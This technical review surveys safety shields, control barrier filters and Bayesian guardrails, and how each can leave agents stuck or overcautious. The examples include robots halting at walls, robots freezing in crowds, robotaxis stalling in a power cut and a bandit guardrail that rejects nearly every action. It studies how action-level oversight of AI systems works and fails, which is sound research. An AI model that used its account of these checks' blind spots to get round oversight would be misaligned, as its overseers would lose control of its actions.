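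An absolute threshold has a similar fault, even if the shield looks ahead over the whole run. With riskless waiting, a 25-step horizon and a threshold of λ = 5%, the shield calculates a 2% risk for the first crossing, because the calculation has the robot wait from then on. It repeats this calculation before every later crossing and allows them all, so the total risk is again 39.7%.

Könighofer and colleagues mention a stricter shield that blocks an action if any behaviour that might follow it would be too risky. On the road, it would forbid crossing while three or more steps remain, because three crossings carry a risk of 5.88%, which is above the 5% limit. The robot would wait for 23 steps and could then cross twice. If all crossings are worth 10, no plan without randomising does better. If the crossings at steps 10 and 20 are worth 50, the robot misses both and earns about 19, whereas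 a policy within that limit could earn about 102.

A strict threshold often slows an agent down without stopping it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a simulation in which a drone delivers a parcel among buildings, with a 5% chance at each move that the wind pushes it off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and had thresholds of 0, 3% and 5%. At 3% and 5%, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, a little further from the walls than the shortest path. At 0, it learned to fly all the way around the buildings and earned less reward, but it still delivered the parcel because a route without risk existed.

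In Snake, a shield with a 1% threshold kept an agent from eating apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave the other snake time to eat its own apples and win. The agent earned slightly less reward in training than one whose shield had a 50% threshold, even though both received penalties for blocked moves.

Computing a shield while the agent is running can cause a further delay. The computation time grows exponentially with the number of steps the shield looks ahead. In Snake it stayed below a second for up to 17 steps, but Könighofer and colleagues can't guarantee a maximum. They recommend the method only where the agent can do something harmless, such as wait, if the analysis isn't finished in time. An agent with such a shield may therefore stand still because the calculation is late.

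### Shields that keep the goal within reach

A shield that only prevents harm will let an agent wait forever if waiting is harmless. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues require the agent both to avoid all bad states and to reach a goal state with probability one. Their reach-avoid shield allows an action only if the agent can still do both afterwards. This keeps the agent out of dead ends, which are harmless but offer no way to the goal.

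The shield can't make the agent go to the goal, but Carr and colleagues prove that the agent gets there with probability one if its policy is fair, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. A policy is fair if it gives each allowed action some fixed positive probability, but not if it always waits when the shield also allows it to move.

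In their tasks, the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in and allows an action only if it is acceptable in all of them. It needs a model of which transitions are possible, but not of how probable they are. A shield that only prevents harm remains safe if the model includes some transitions that can't really happen. But the model must include exactly the possible transitions if the shield is to guarantee that the goal stays reachable, because an imaginary transition could make a dead end look like a route to the goal.

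Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid tasks for 5,000 episodes each. Without a shield, the agents violated the safety requirement in an average of 3,153 episodes, and with one they never did. When the researchers switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the agents averaged 1,867 episodes with violations. When the researchers phased it out gradually, the average was only 27, so an agent can learn to stay largely safe without a shield if it loses the shield slowly. In a maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 with one.

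One of the unshielded agents became idle because of the way it learned. Its task was to cross a grid guarded by patrolling robots, and Carr and colleagues set the rewards at 1,000 for reaching the goal, −1,000 for being caught and −1 for each step. The agent learned to stay in a corner that the patrols couldn't reach, which earned −100 over a run of 100 steps, while the best policy earned 991.

An agent that eventually reaches its goal can also take too long to be useful. In one task, the agent had to get past a faster robot to an escape door. Moving at random, it reached the door in about 1% of runs without the shield and 8% with it. The shield improved the results of learning only marginally, because it seldom restricted the agent and the moves it blocked mostly had a very low risk of collision. Carr and colleagues note that one can also compute reach-avoid shields that guarantee arrival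 within a set number of steps.

Safety rules can also forbid aimless movement. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents shields that can forbid an agent from moving in loops, and a method for proving in advance that such a shield will always have a safe action available. In a navigation task and a multi-agent simulation, these shields kept the agents safe without reducing their success rate.

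## Robots that stop: safety filters at obstacles and in crowds

A shield picks from a finite list of actions, but a robot that sets its own velocity has infinitely many to choose from. Control engineers therefore tend to replace an unsafe command with the closest safe one instead of just rejecting it. Such a filter may change very little and still stop a robot permanently, because it corrects only the current command and can't plan a detour.

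### The smallest safe change to a command

Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, use such filters on four-legged and humanoid robots and give a compact definition. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive where the robot is safe and negative where it is not. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a common choice. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

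$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where α is a positive constant. Far from an obstacle h is large, so the robot may approach quickly. Closer in, it has to slow down, and at h = 0 it may not get any closer. A robot that starts in the safe region therefore never leaves it. If some available command always satisfies the limit, h is a control barrier function.

For a robot that moves at exactly the velocity u it receives, dh/dt equals ∇h(x)·u, where the gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest. Given a desired velocity u_des, the filter sends

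$$u^*=\arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot u\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x).$$

If the desired velocity is within the limit, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough velocity away from the obstacle to meet the limit, without changing the sideways motion.

### Stuck behind a wall

Put the goal at the origin and a wall between the points (1, −2) and (1, 2). The robot starts on the far side, at (3, 1), and its desired velocity is −x, which points straight at the goal. In front of the wall h is x₁ − 1. With α = 2, the filter requires only that

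$$u_1\ \ge\ -2\,(x_1-1).$$

The robot drives straight at the goal until x₁ = 2, where the limit starts to bind. From then on,

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=-2\,(x_1-1),\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt}=-x_2.$$

Both the gap to the wall and the sideways offset shrink exponentially, so the robot moves towards (1, 0). After five units of time it is within 0.01 of that point. At (1, 0) the desired velocity is (−1, 0), which points straight into the wall, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stands still.

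A path of length 4.2 leads from there around the end of the wall to the goal. To take it, the robot would first have to increase its distance from the goal from 1 to 2.2, but under this command and filter that distance never increases. Pushing the robot to (1, 0.5) doesn't free it either, because its sideways velocity there is −0.5 and it slides back.

The robot stops needlessly because its command never includes a detour and the filter can't plan one. The filter isn't too strict, since it permits any movement along the wall, and a robot told to go to (1, 4) first and then to the goal would arrive. The perfect-filter theorem doesn't rule out this standstill because it concerns the best policy an agent can learn behind a filter, and this robot follows a fixed rule.

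### Why a round obstacle is easier

Now replace the wall with a disc of radius 1 centred at (3, 0), again with the robot on the far side. Let θ be the robot's angle around the disc, measured from the farthest point, (4, 0). Once the filter has removed the motion into the disc, a robot on its surface slides round it at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=3\sin\theta.$$

At θ = 0 the rate is zero, so a robot that arrives exactly along the line through the disc and the goal will stop. Any offset from that line grows, so a robot one degree off it gets a quarter of the way round in about 1.6 units of time and then continues to the goal. The stopping point is a saddle point, which the robot reaches only from a thin set of starting positions, and a little sensor noise is enough to free the robot.

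In both examples, a robot on the obstacle's surface slides in whichever direction brings it closer to the goal. On the wall, (1, 0) is the point closest to the goal, so the robot ends up there. On the disc, (4, 0) is the point farthest from the goal, so the robot slides away from it.

However, a robot can also get stuck behind a round obstacle. Suppose the controller corrects sideways errors five times as strongly, so that the desired velocity is (−x₁, −5x₂). The rate becomes sin θ (3 − 4 cos θ), so the robot moves back towards θ = 0 from anywhere within 41 degrees and gets stuck behind the disc. Without the disc, it would reach the goal, as the first robot would.

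### How common halting points are

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) work out the general theory in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. They assume that the system would always reach its goal without the filter, and look for "undesired equilibria", places other than the goal where the filtered system stands still. They prove that these lie only on the boundary of the safe region. For the simple robot above, the undesired equilibria are the places on the boundary where the command points straight into the obstacle.

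The positions of these points don't depend on α or on which function h the designer uses to describe the obstacle. Raising α loosens the filter, so a robot that gets stuck at a wall would approach it faster but still stop at the same place.

Mestres and colleagues show that if every halting point around a single obstacle of limited size in the plane is either a saddle point or stable, the saddle points outnumber the stable ones by exactly one, so the total is odd. The disc has one saddle point under the first command, and two saddle points and one stable point under the second. With certain filter settings that rule out endless circling, there is always at least one halting point. Intuitively, some starting positions lead the robot round the left side of the obstacle and others round the right, so if the rule varies smoothly with position, some position in between must lead it round neither.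 The best possible result with such a filter is therefore a single saddle point.

Dented obstacles are worse. If a peanut-shaped obstacle has its long side facing the goal, a robot heading straight for the goal from behind it settles in the dent. In another example, with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle and a system that has only one control input, every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal has a stable halting point, though a nonlinear controller might avoid it. In three dimensions, a filtered system can also orbit an obstacle forever, which a test for motionless robots would miss.

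Reis and colleagues extend the theory to several obstacles whose boundaries may cross. Where two boundaries meet, the simple robot stops if

$$u_{\text{des}}=-\lambda_1\nabla h_1-\lambda_2\nabla h_2\qquad\text{for some }\lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge 0.$$

At a single smooth surface, a robot comes to a standstill only when its command points straight into the surface. In a corner, it can get stuck under a much wider range of commands, because any direction between the perpendiculars to the two surfaces stops it.

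### Robots that block each other

Other robots are obstacles too, and they may be running the same filter. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, call a robot deadlocked if its filter outputs zero velocity although its desired velocity is not zero. They analyse two robots that meet head-on, each with its goal beyond the other. Both slow down and stop at exactly the required safety distance. The proof covers every choice of controller strength, so giving one robot a stronger controller than the other doesn't prevent the deadlock.

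A small push can separate deadlocked robots, but Grover and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee they won't deadlock again. The number of arrangements in which robots can deadlock also grows combinatorially with the number of robots. In one of their laboratory demonstrations, three small wheeled robots froze until a person intervened. Their own method detects deadlock, then switches to a controller that provably frees the robots without a collision. They demonstrated it with two and three robots, both in simulation and on real robots.

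Each robot in such a standoff is behaving safely, and stops because its filter blocks every move towards its goal. To end the standoff, at least one robot must move sideways or back, but nothing in its own command directs it to do so.

### Adding a way round

Some engineers add a second condition to the filter that requires the robot to make progress towards its goal. Xue and Figueroa (2026), in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, explain why this often isn't enough. Getting round an obstacle may require moving away from the goal temporarily, as at the wall, and a condition that rewards only getting closer discourages this. The added condition can remove the points on the boundary where the robot halts, but leave it circling near the obstacle instead.

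Xue and Figueroa's method adds a constraint that guides the robot along the obstacle's surface. One version reduces the number of halting points for star-shaped obstacles, which contain a point with a clear straight line to every part of the boundary. A second version eliminates halting points for dented obstacles of any shape. The researchers prove that the robot reaches its goal if their assumptions hold, and they support the proofs with simulations and tests on real robots among static and moving obstacles.

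Reis and colleagues describe a method that mathematically deforms the map until every obstacle is a ball, which then moves out of the robot's way. According to Xue and Figueroa, the method works only in static surroundings, and many dented obstacles have no ready formula for the deformation. Another method uses a neural network to predict how long the robot will be deadlocked and adjusts α accordingly. Since α doesn't affect where the halting points are, this can only help by changing how the robot approaches them.

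Xue and Figueroa's guarantee applies to a robot modelled as a point with a safety margin around it, and it excludes tight passages, where the margin itself can block the route. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening to a four-legged Spot robot inspecting underground corridors. The filter kept the robot's centre at least 0.8 metres from every point its laser scanner detected, so the robot needed a gap of 1.6 metres. The space between a door and a misplaced object was wide enough for the robot's body but narrower than 1.6 metres, and the robot deadlocked.

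They then replaced the circular margin with an ellipse that turns with the body, reaching 0.9 metres to the front and back but only 0.45 to the sides, and the robot walked through. The comparison covers a single gap, and the margin was not the only problem in the first run, because a planning fault had also placed the robot's target inside the forbidden zone. Still, unlike at the wall, the filter here had removed every route, so no command could have got the robot through until someone changed the filter.

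### The freezing robot problem

People are harder to avoid than walls because a robot has to guess where they will be. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe what they call the freezing robot problem. Once a dense crowd passes a certain level of complexity, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves.

Uncertainty about where people will walk can be enough to make a robot stop. In a simple example, three people walk towards a robot in a corridor 6 metres wide, at 1, 3 and 5 metres from the left wall. The robot predicts that each person will walk straight ahead. The standard deviation of their predicted sideways position is 0.3 metres after one second and grows with the square root of time. The robot avoids everywhere within two standard deviations of a predicted position.

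| Time ahead | Standard deviation | Zone blocked by each person | Gap between neighbouring zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.3 m | 1.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 4 seconds | 0.6 m | 2.4 m | None |

If the robot will meet the three people in four seconds, it treats the whole corridor as blocked, even though the people will actually leave almost as much room as they do now. *Beyond Omakase* (Kamikubo, Kayukawa and colleagues, 2025) similarly attributes freezing to inflated zones around pedestrians that block every usable path.

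Trautman and Krause argue that individual prediction and its uncertainty have little to do with the problem, so predicting each person more accurately would not solve it. Suppose the robot knew exactly where each person would walk if it weren't there. In a dense crowd, those paths might be only 40 centimetres apart, too close for a robot half a metre wide to pass between them. People get through such crowds because others make room for them, but a forecast that leaves out the robot doesn't include the room people would make for it.

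Both explanations can be right, but for different crowds. Sharper predictions would have reopened the gaps in the corridor, but they wouldn't open any where people walk closer together than the width of the robot. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study before 2010 used a planner that first predicted how people would move and then chose the robot's path, which is the design the argument applies to.

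The alternative is to predict the robot and the people together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, develop such a model, called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process here is a probability distribution over a person's whole future path. The model multiplies the separate distributions for the robot and each person by a factor that is close to zero whenever two paths come too near each other:

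$$P(\text{all paths})\ \propto\ \psi(\text{all paths})\prod_i P(\text{path}_i).$$

The most probable combination of paths can now be one in which the robot moves forward and two people each step slightly aside, so the planner can choose to go forward. The older design fixed the people's paths before choosing the robot's, which ruled out this combination.

Trautman and colleagues tested the idea in 488 runs through dense crowds in a university dining hall. At close to one person per square metre, the version that also modelled people's possible destinations did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This is good evidence for modelling cooperation, and it shows that the more cautious assumption didn't make the robot safer. The method depends on people making room, though, so the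 robot may drive into people who are looking at their phones.

Kamikubo and colleagues looked at a remedy outside the planner. They had 13 blind participants try a museum guide robot in crowds and queues. Participants often asked the robot about the surroundings and then dealt with the crowd themselves. They also suggested that the robot could alert bystanders or ask them for help. Asking people to let the robot pass can open a gap that the planner would not have found by predicting their movements.

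### Success, collisions and freezing in denser crowds

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, simulated much denser crowds, with 11 to 21 pedestrians in a 3-by-3-metre square. The robot had 100 time steps to reach a random goal. They compared six methods, running each 500 times at every crowd size, and counted a run as a safe success only if the robot reached the goal without touching anyone.

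One of the methods, Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), works much like a filter. At each step it calculates which velocities would avoid a collision if everyone did their share of the avoiding, and picks one of them. The new method is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with no filter. During training, the policy is penalized for coming too close to people, but the penalty shrinks as the crowd gets denser. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with at most 16 pedestrians.

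| Method | Safe success, 11 pedestrians | 17 pedestrians | 21 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| New learned policy | 96.2% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| LSTM-RL, learned from similar observations without the closeness penalty | 91.2% | 83.6% | 74.8% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 87.8% | 74.8% |
| Social force model, which treats people as repelling each other | 42.6% | 36.4% | 29.0% |
| DS-RNN, an earlier learned policy | 43.6% | 28.2% | 12.0% |
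| SARL, an earlier learned policy | 47.0% | 28.0% | 9.8% |

ORCA rarely collided, but it froze more as the crowd grew, because it often had no collision-free velocity left. It froze even though it received everyone's true position and velocity, which the learned policies did not. This supports the view that uncertainty isn't the main cause of freezing. But ORCA also assumes that people help avoid collisions, so assuming cooperation isn't enough to prevent freezing if the robot plans only its next velocity.

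The new policy moved slowly enough to count as stopped in fewer than 1% of time steps at every crowd size. It reached its goal in more than 98% of runs, even in the densest crowd, where only 86.4% of runs were free of collisions. In that crowd, then, it reached the goal after touching someone in more than one run in nine. Whether that is better than stopping depends on how hard the contact is, which a collision count doesn't measure. The earlier learned policies, DS-RNN and SARL, froze more as the crowd grew but still collided often.

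The shrinking penalty accounts for part of the result. With 21 pedestrians, the policy's safe success rate was 79.6% without the closeness penalty and 80.4% with a penalty that didn't shrink. Such a penalty adds up over every person nearby, so in a dense crowd it can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed rules, and real ones may make more or less room for a robot.

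### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars froze mid-ride across the city. Some stopped short of dark traffic lights with their hazard lights on, according to Fortune (2025), and others stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo paused its service.

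Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car occasionally requests a confirmation check before it proceeds, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The company said its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully on the day of the outage. It told Smart Cities Dive that, because of the scale of the outage, some vehicles stood still for longer than usual while they confirmed the state of an intersection. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) linked the incident to the danger of cars losing contact with their remote human helpers.

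On this account, the cars stopped because their default action was to wait for an answer, not because they had run out of safe paths like a robot in a crowd. A check that causes a short delay at one broken traffic light can cause a long one when lights fail all over the city and many cars request checks at once. Waymo said it would update its software to handle power cuts better. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable". The 7,000 successes and the videos of stalled cars don't show how often the cars failed, since it wasn't clear how many were on the road.

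Stopping may well have been the cautious choice for the passengers of a single car. But the stopped cars got in other people's way, like the taxi that blocked emergency personnel in Austin, and here the harm grew with the number of cars that stopped. Axios warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. A filter that checks one car at a time and counts only that car's collisions would rate each of those stops as safe.

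## A Bayesian guardrail that rejects almost everything

The robot in the corridor could not move forward because it avoided every place where a person might plausibly walk. A filter can be just as cautious about the whole world if it judges each action by the worst theory that still fits the evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a filter for AI systems, called a guardrail. The researchers describe the method as rejection sampling, in which the guardrail rejects a candidate action if its probability of harm may be too high. A probabilistic shield needs a correct model of the environment, but this guardrail only needs the correct model to be among those it considers. The drawback is that it tends to overestimate risk, and in the researchers' experiment its most cautious settings rejected almost every action.

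### Why an average can understate harm

A theory, in this setting, is a full account of how observations come about, including how likely each action is to cause harm. The guardrail starts with a prior probability P(i) for each theory i. After the observations Z₁ to Z_t, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability, which is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory gave to those observations:

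$$P(i\mid Z_{1:t})\ \propto\ P(i)\,P_i(Z_{1:t}).$$

Suppose a robot has to carry a load over a wooden footbridge. Three theories about the bridge were equally likely at first, and an inspection has since changed their probabilities.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the bridge gives way at a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 70% | 1% |
| The bridge is worn | 25% | 5% |
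| The bridge is rotten | 5% | 60% |

The posterior-weighted average risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% + 0.05 × 60%, or just under 5%. A filter with a per-action limit of 10% would accept the crossing. If the bridge is rotten, the true risk is 60%, about twelve times the average.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. A vote gives the right answer only if the majority agrees with that person. If the committee always adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate, it will never underestimate the harm.

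The average is still accurate if the posterior is right, since about 5% of crossings in situations like this one will end badly. But Bengio and colleagues want a guaranteed bound on the risk at the particular bridge in front of the robot, which the average can't provide.

### Choosing which theories count as plausible

With enough theories, at least one will predict disaster for any action, so the guardrail can't simply take the maximum over all of them. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps the n-th theory, iₙ, if

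$$P(i_n\mid Z_{1:t})\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(i_m\mid Z_{1:t}).$$

A theory is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more theories. For the bridge, with a limit of 10%, the choice of α has the following effects.

| α | Plausible theories | Highest risk among them | Decision |
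|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.26 | Sound | 1% | Accept |
| Between 0.05 and 0.26 | Sound, worn | 5% | Accept |
| 0.05 or below | Sound, worn, rotten | 60% | Reject |

Proposition 4.5 of the paper gives the condition under which the highest risk in the set is a true upper bound. Let i\* be the correct theory, H the event of harm, and δ the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate. If α < δP(i\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time t and for every action and context x,

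$$P(H\mid Z_{1:t},i^*,x)\ \le\ \max_{i\ \text{plausible}}P(H\mid Z_{1:t},i,x).$$

The set of theories must be finite or countable, and it must include the correct theory with a prior above zero. The observations don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's choices affect what it observes.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the correct theory's posterior. Write w_j for the current posterior of theory j, w\* for that of the correct theory, and P_j(z) for the probability that theory j gives to the next observation z. If there are finitely many possible observations, the expected value of the reciprocal after the next one is

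$$\sum_{z:\,P_{i^*}(z)>0} P_{i^*}(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_jP_j(z)}{w^*P_{i^*}(z)}\ \le\ \frac{1}{w^*}\sum_j w_j\sum_z P_j(z)=\frac{1}{w^*}.$$

So the reciprocal never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the correct theory's posterior never falls below δP(i\*), which is greater than α. Any theory with a posterior of at least α is plausible, because the sum in the definition can't exceed 1. In that case the correct theory stays in the set, and the maximum over the set is at least the true risk.

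In the bridge example, each prior was one third, so a designer who tolerates δ = 10% needs an α below 0.033. At α = 0.03, the guardrail estimates the risk at 60% and rejects the crossing. If the bridge is sound, this estimate is sixty times the true risk, and the robot stands still unnecessarily.

One observation would be enough for the guardrail to let the robot cross. If someone pushes an equally heavy cart across the bridge safely, the posterior of the rotten-bridge theory drops to 2.1%, which removes the theory from the set and leaves 5% as the highest remaining risk. But the robot can't make this observation itself, because the guardrail blocks it from crossing.

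### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit, a decision problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of a fixed set of actions, called arms. Their bandit has 10 arms, each with ten features that are 0 or 1 and known to the agent. The rewards depend on a hidden list of ten weights, one per feature, which are also 0 or 1. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where the feature and the weight are both 1, and each actual reward adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists of weights is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start. The agent picks arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward.

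An episode lasts at most 25 steps. It ends early if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which makes the bandit explode, or if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The researchers set the threshold at the best arm's expected average reward, about 4.1. They ran 10,000 episodes and varied the rejection limit C, the highest estimated risk at which a guardrail accepts an arm.

| Guardrail | Risk estimate it compares with C | Outcome |
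|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true risk | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | The average over all theories | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | The highest risk among many theories | Rejects almost all actions; few deaths, little reward |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | The highest risk among very few theories | Rarely rejects; frequent deaths |
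| Product rule | The risk under the theory with the largest product of posterior and risk | About as cautious as the plausible set with low α |

The product rule comes from another result in the paper, and that result assumes independent observations. The assumption fails here because the agent's choices change as it learns. For the bridge, the product rule would also have picked the rotten-bridge theory, since its product, 0.05 × 0.6, is the largest of the three.

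The set-up explains why the plausible-set guardrail rejects so much. Each theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so the proposition requires an α below 1/1,024 whatever the value of δ. With such an α, all 1,024 theories are plausible at the first step, including the one where all the weights are 1. Under that theory, an arm's average reward equals its number of 1s. An arm with two 1s has a 2% risk of exploding and passes at C = 0.1, but an arm with three has a 13% risk and fails.

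Only about one arm in 18 has two 1s or fewer, so in roughly 57% of episodes the guardrail rejects all ten arms at the first step, and the episode ends before the agent has done anything. A guardrail that averaged over the theories would accept arms with up to four 1s and would leave the agent without an arm at the first step in less than 1% of episodes. Nearly all of this difference arises because the stricter guardrail overestimates risk.

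The cheating guardrail has the opposite problem of allowing too much. Its risk estimates are exact, yet at C = 0.1 the agent often died. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would die with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%, because small risks add up, as they do at the road crossing. Exact estimates don't make the agent safe when the per-action limit is too loose for the length of the run. Overestimating the risk can hide this fault, since a guardrail that doubles every estimate behaves as if C were half as large.

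A guardrail that often overestimates risk can still be unsafe. The researchers let an agent pick arms uniformly for another 10,000 episodes, with no rejections or deaths, and compared the guardrail's estimates with the true risks. At larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk far more often than the proposition requires, but most of the overestimates were for less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, it usually underestimated the risk.

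### How much the bandit shows

In this bandit, a high reward causes the explosion, so the best arms are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues designed it this way to imitate situations in which what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Any strict limit will therefore reduce the agent's reward, even if the guardrail uses a correct model of the bandit. As in the road-crossing example, an overcautious agent should be compared with one that meets the same safety requirement, not with a reckless one.

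When danger and reward are unrelated, a filter can block the dangerous actions and leave many good ones, so the bandit probably exaggerates the loss in such cases. But the guardrail would still overestimate danger, because it rates any poorly understood action by the most pessimistic theory in the plausible set, whatever reward the action might earn.

Ending the episode when no arm passes also makes rejection look harsh, but letting the agent wait wouldn't help here. The agent learns only from the rewards of the arms it pulls, so if it waited, its beliefs would stay the same and the guardrail would reject the same ten arms at the next step.

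### Deferring to a mentor

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is how to limit overcaution without underestimating harm. They note that some simple theories may wrongly predict harm from harmless actions and still fit an arbitrarily large set of data. Suppose a theory is correct about every action the agent has taken so far, but predicts disaster for one it has never tried. Until somebody tries that action, no observation can lower the theory's probability relative to the correct theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor to demonstrate harmless behaviour as a remedy.

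The suggestion comes from Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, who describe an idealised "pessimistic" agent. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and takes the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case among those models:

$$V_{\text{pess}}=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\ \text{in the top models}}V_\nu^{\pi},$$

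where V is the expected discounted return of policy π in model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This agent isn't an action filter. It compares whole policies, so it can choose a detour that a filter on single actions would never propose.

At each step the agent can also let the mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe, choose the action. To decide, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates the return V_mentor that such a mentor would earn in such a world. It defers if

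$$V_{\text{mentor}}>V_{\text{pess}}+Z\qquad\text{or}\qquad V_{\text{pess}}=0,$$

where Z is a random positive number. If V_mentor is 0.6, V_pess is 0.2 and Z is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of 20%. The second condition covers the case in which every policy has a plausible disastrous outcome. A filter would then fall back on waiting or ending the task, but this agent asks for help.

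Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected return eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The mentor's actions provide the evidence that the bridge robot couldn't collect itself. As the agent sees these actions turn out well, models that predicted they would end in disaster lose probability, and the worst-case value of imitating the mentor rises towards its true value.

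The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, choosing heads earns 1 and choosing tails earns ½, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. For an event E, consider a model that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If this model is among the agent's top models, any policy that causes E at once has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

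$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where w_E is the prior probability of that model. The designers don't have to describe E, which could be a catastrophe nobody has thought of. They only need to bound how much computation it takes to recognise it. But this protection relies on the very kind of theory that causes overcaution, because the agent can't tell an untried catastrophe from an untried improvement.

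The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w_E is one in ten thousand and the designers accept a 1% chance that the agent causes E, β must be at least 0.999999. Having the mentor make all the decisions for a long initial period would raise the probability of the relevant models, so a lower β would be enough, but this would take more of the mentor's time.

The performance guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor leaves a task undone because it looks too dangerous, an agent that matches the mentor may leave it undone too. As β approaches 1, the agent also becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, provided such actions aren't too hard to recognise. This almost certainly rules out any better method that requires such an action.

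The proof also doesn't give a time by which the agent will stop asking. Cohen and Hutter explain that a general bound on lost reward is impossible because some environments contain traps from which no agent can recover. Their agent also requires far too much computation except with very simple sets of models.

Cohen acknowledges the drawbacks in a forum post with the same title as the paper, michaelcohen (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is less likely to outperform a person. He writes that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah concludes that such an agent may always defer, and so be of no use. The theorem rules out deferring forever for any β below 1, but an agent that defers for longer than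 anyone will wait is just as useless in practice.

A later post on the same approach, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, accepts that the agent can't act if every action could plausibly end badly. It proposes making the agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether a statement is a lie, and neutral about the rest. Otherwise the agent might avoid ferries on Tuesdays in case God hates people who take them. The post also argues that an overly pessimistic agent fails without causing a catastrophe. That is true of a chatbot that declines to answer, but less true of a car that stops in an intersection.

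### From single answers to a whole deployment

The guardrail became part of a larger programme in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. One of its intended uses is to check the actions of AI agents, still one action at a time. It would estimate the probability of various harms from a proposed action, and allow or block the action according to people's tolerance for risk.

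Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, work out the predictor at the centre of this design and add a limit for the whole deployment. Before the system releases an answer, its guardrail compares the predicted probability of a specified harm H if it releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it. The comparison uses log-odds, logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)):

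$$\Delta=\max\big(0,\ \text{logit}\,P(H\mid\text{release})-\text{logit}\,P(H\mid\text{withhold})\big).$$

The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ reaches a per-query limit. A second limit, A_safe, applies to the whole deployment and caps how much the guarded system may raise the log-odds of H compared with a system that withholds every answer.

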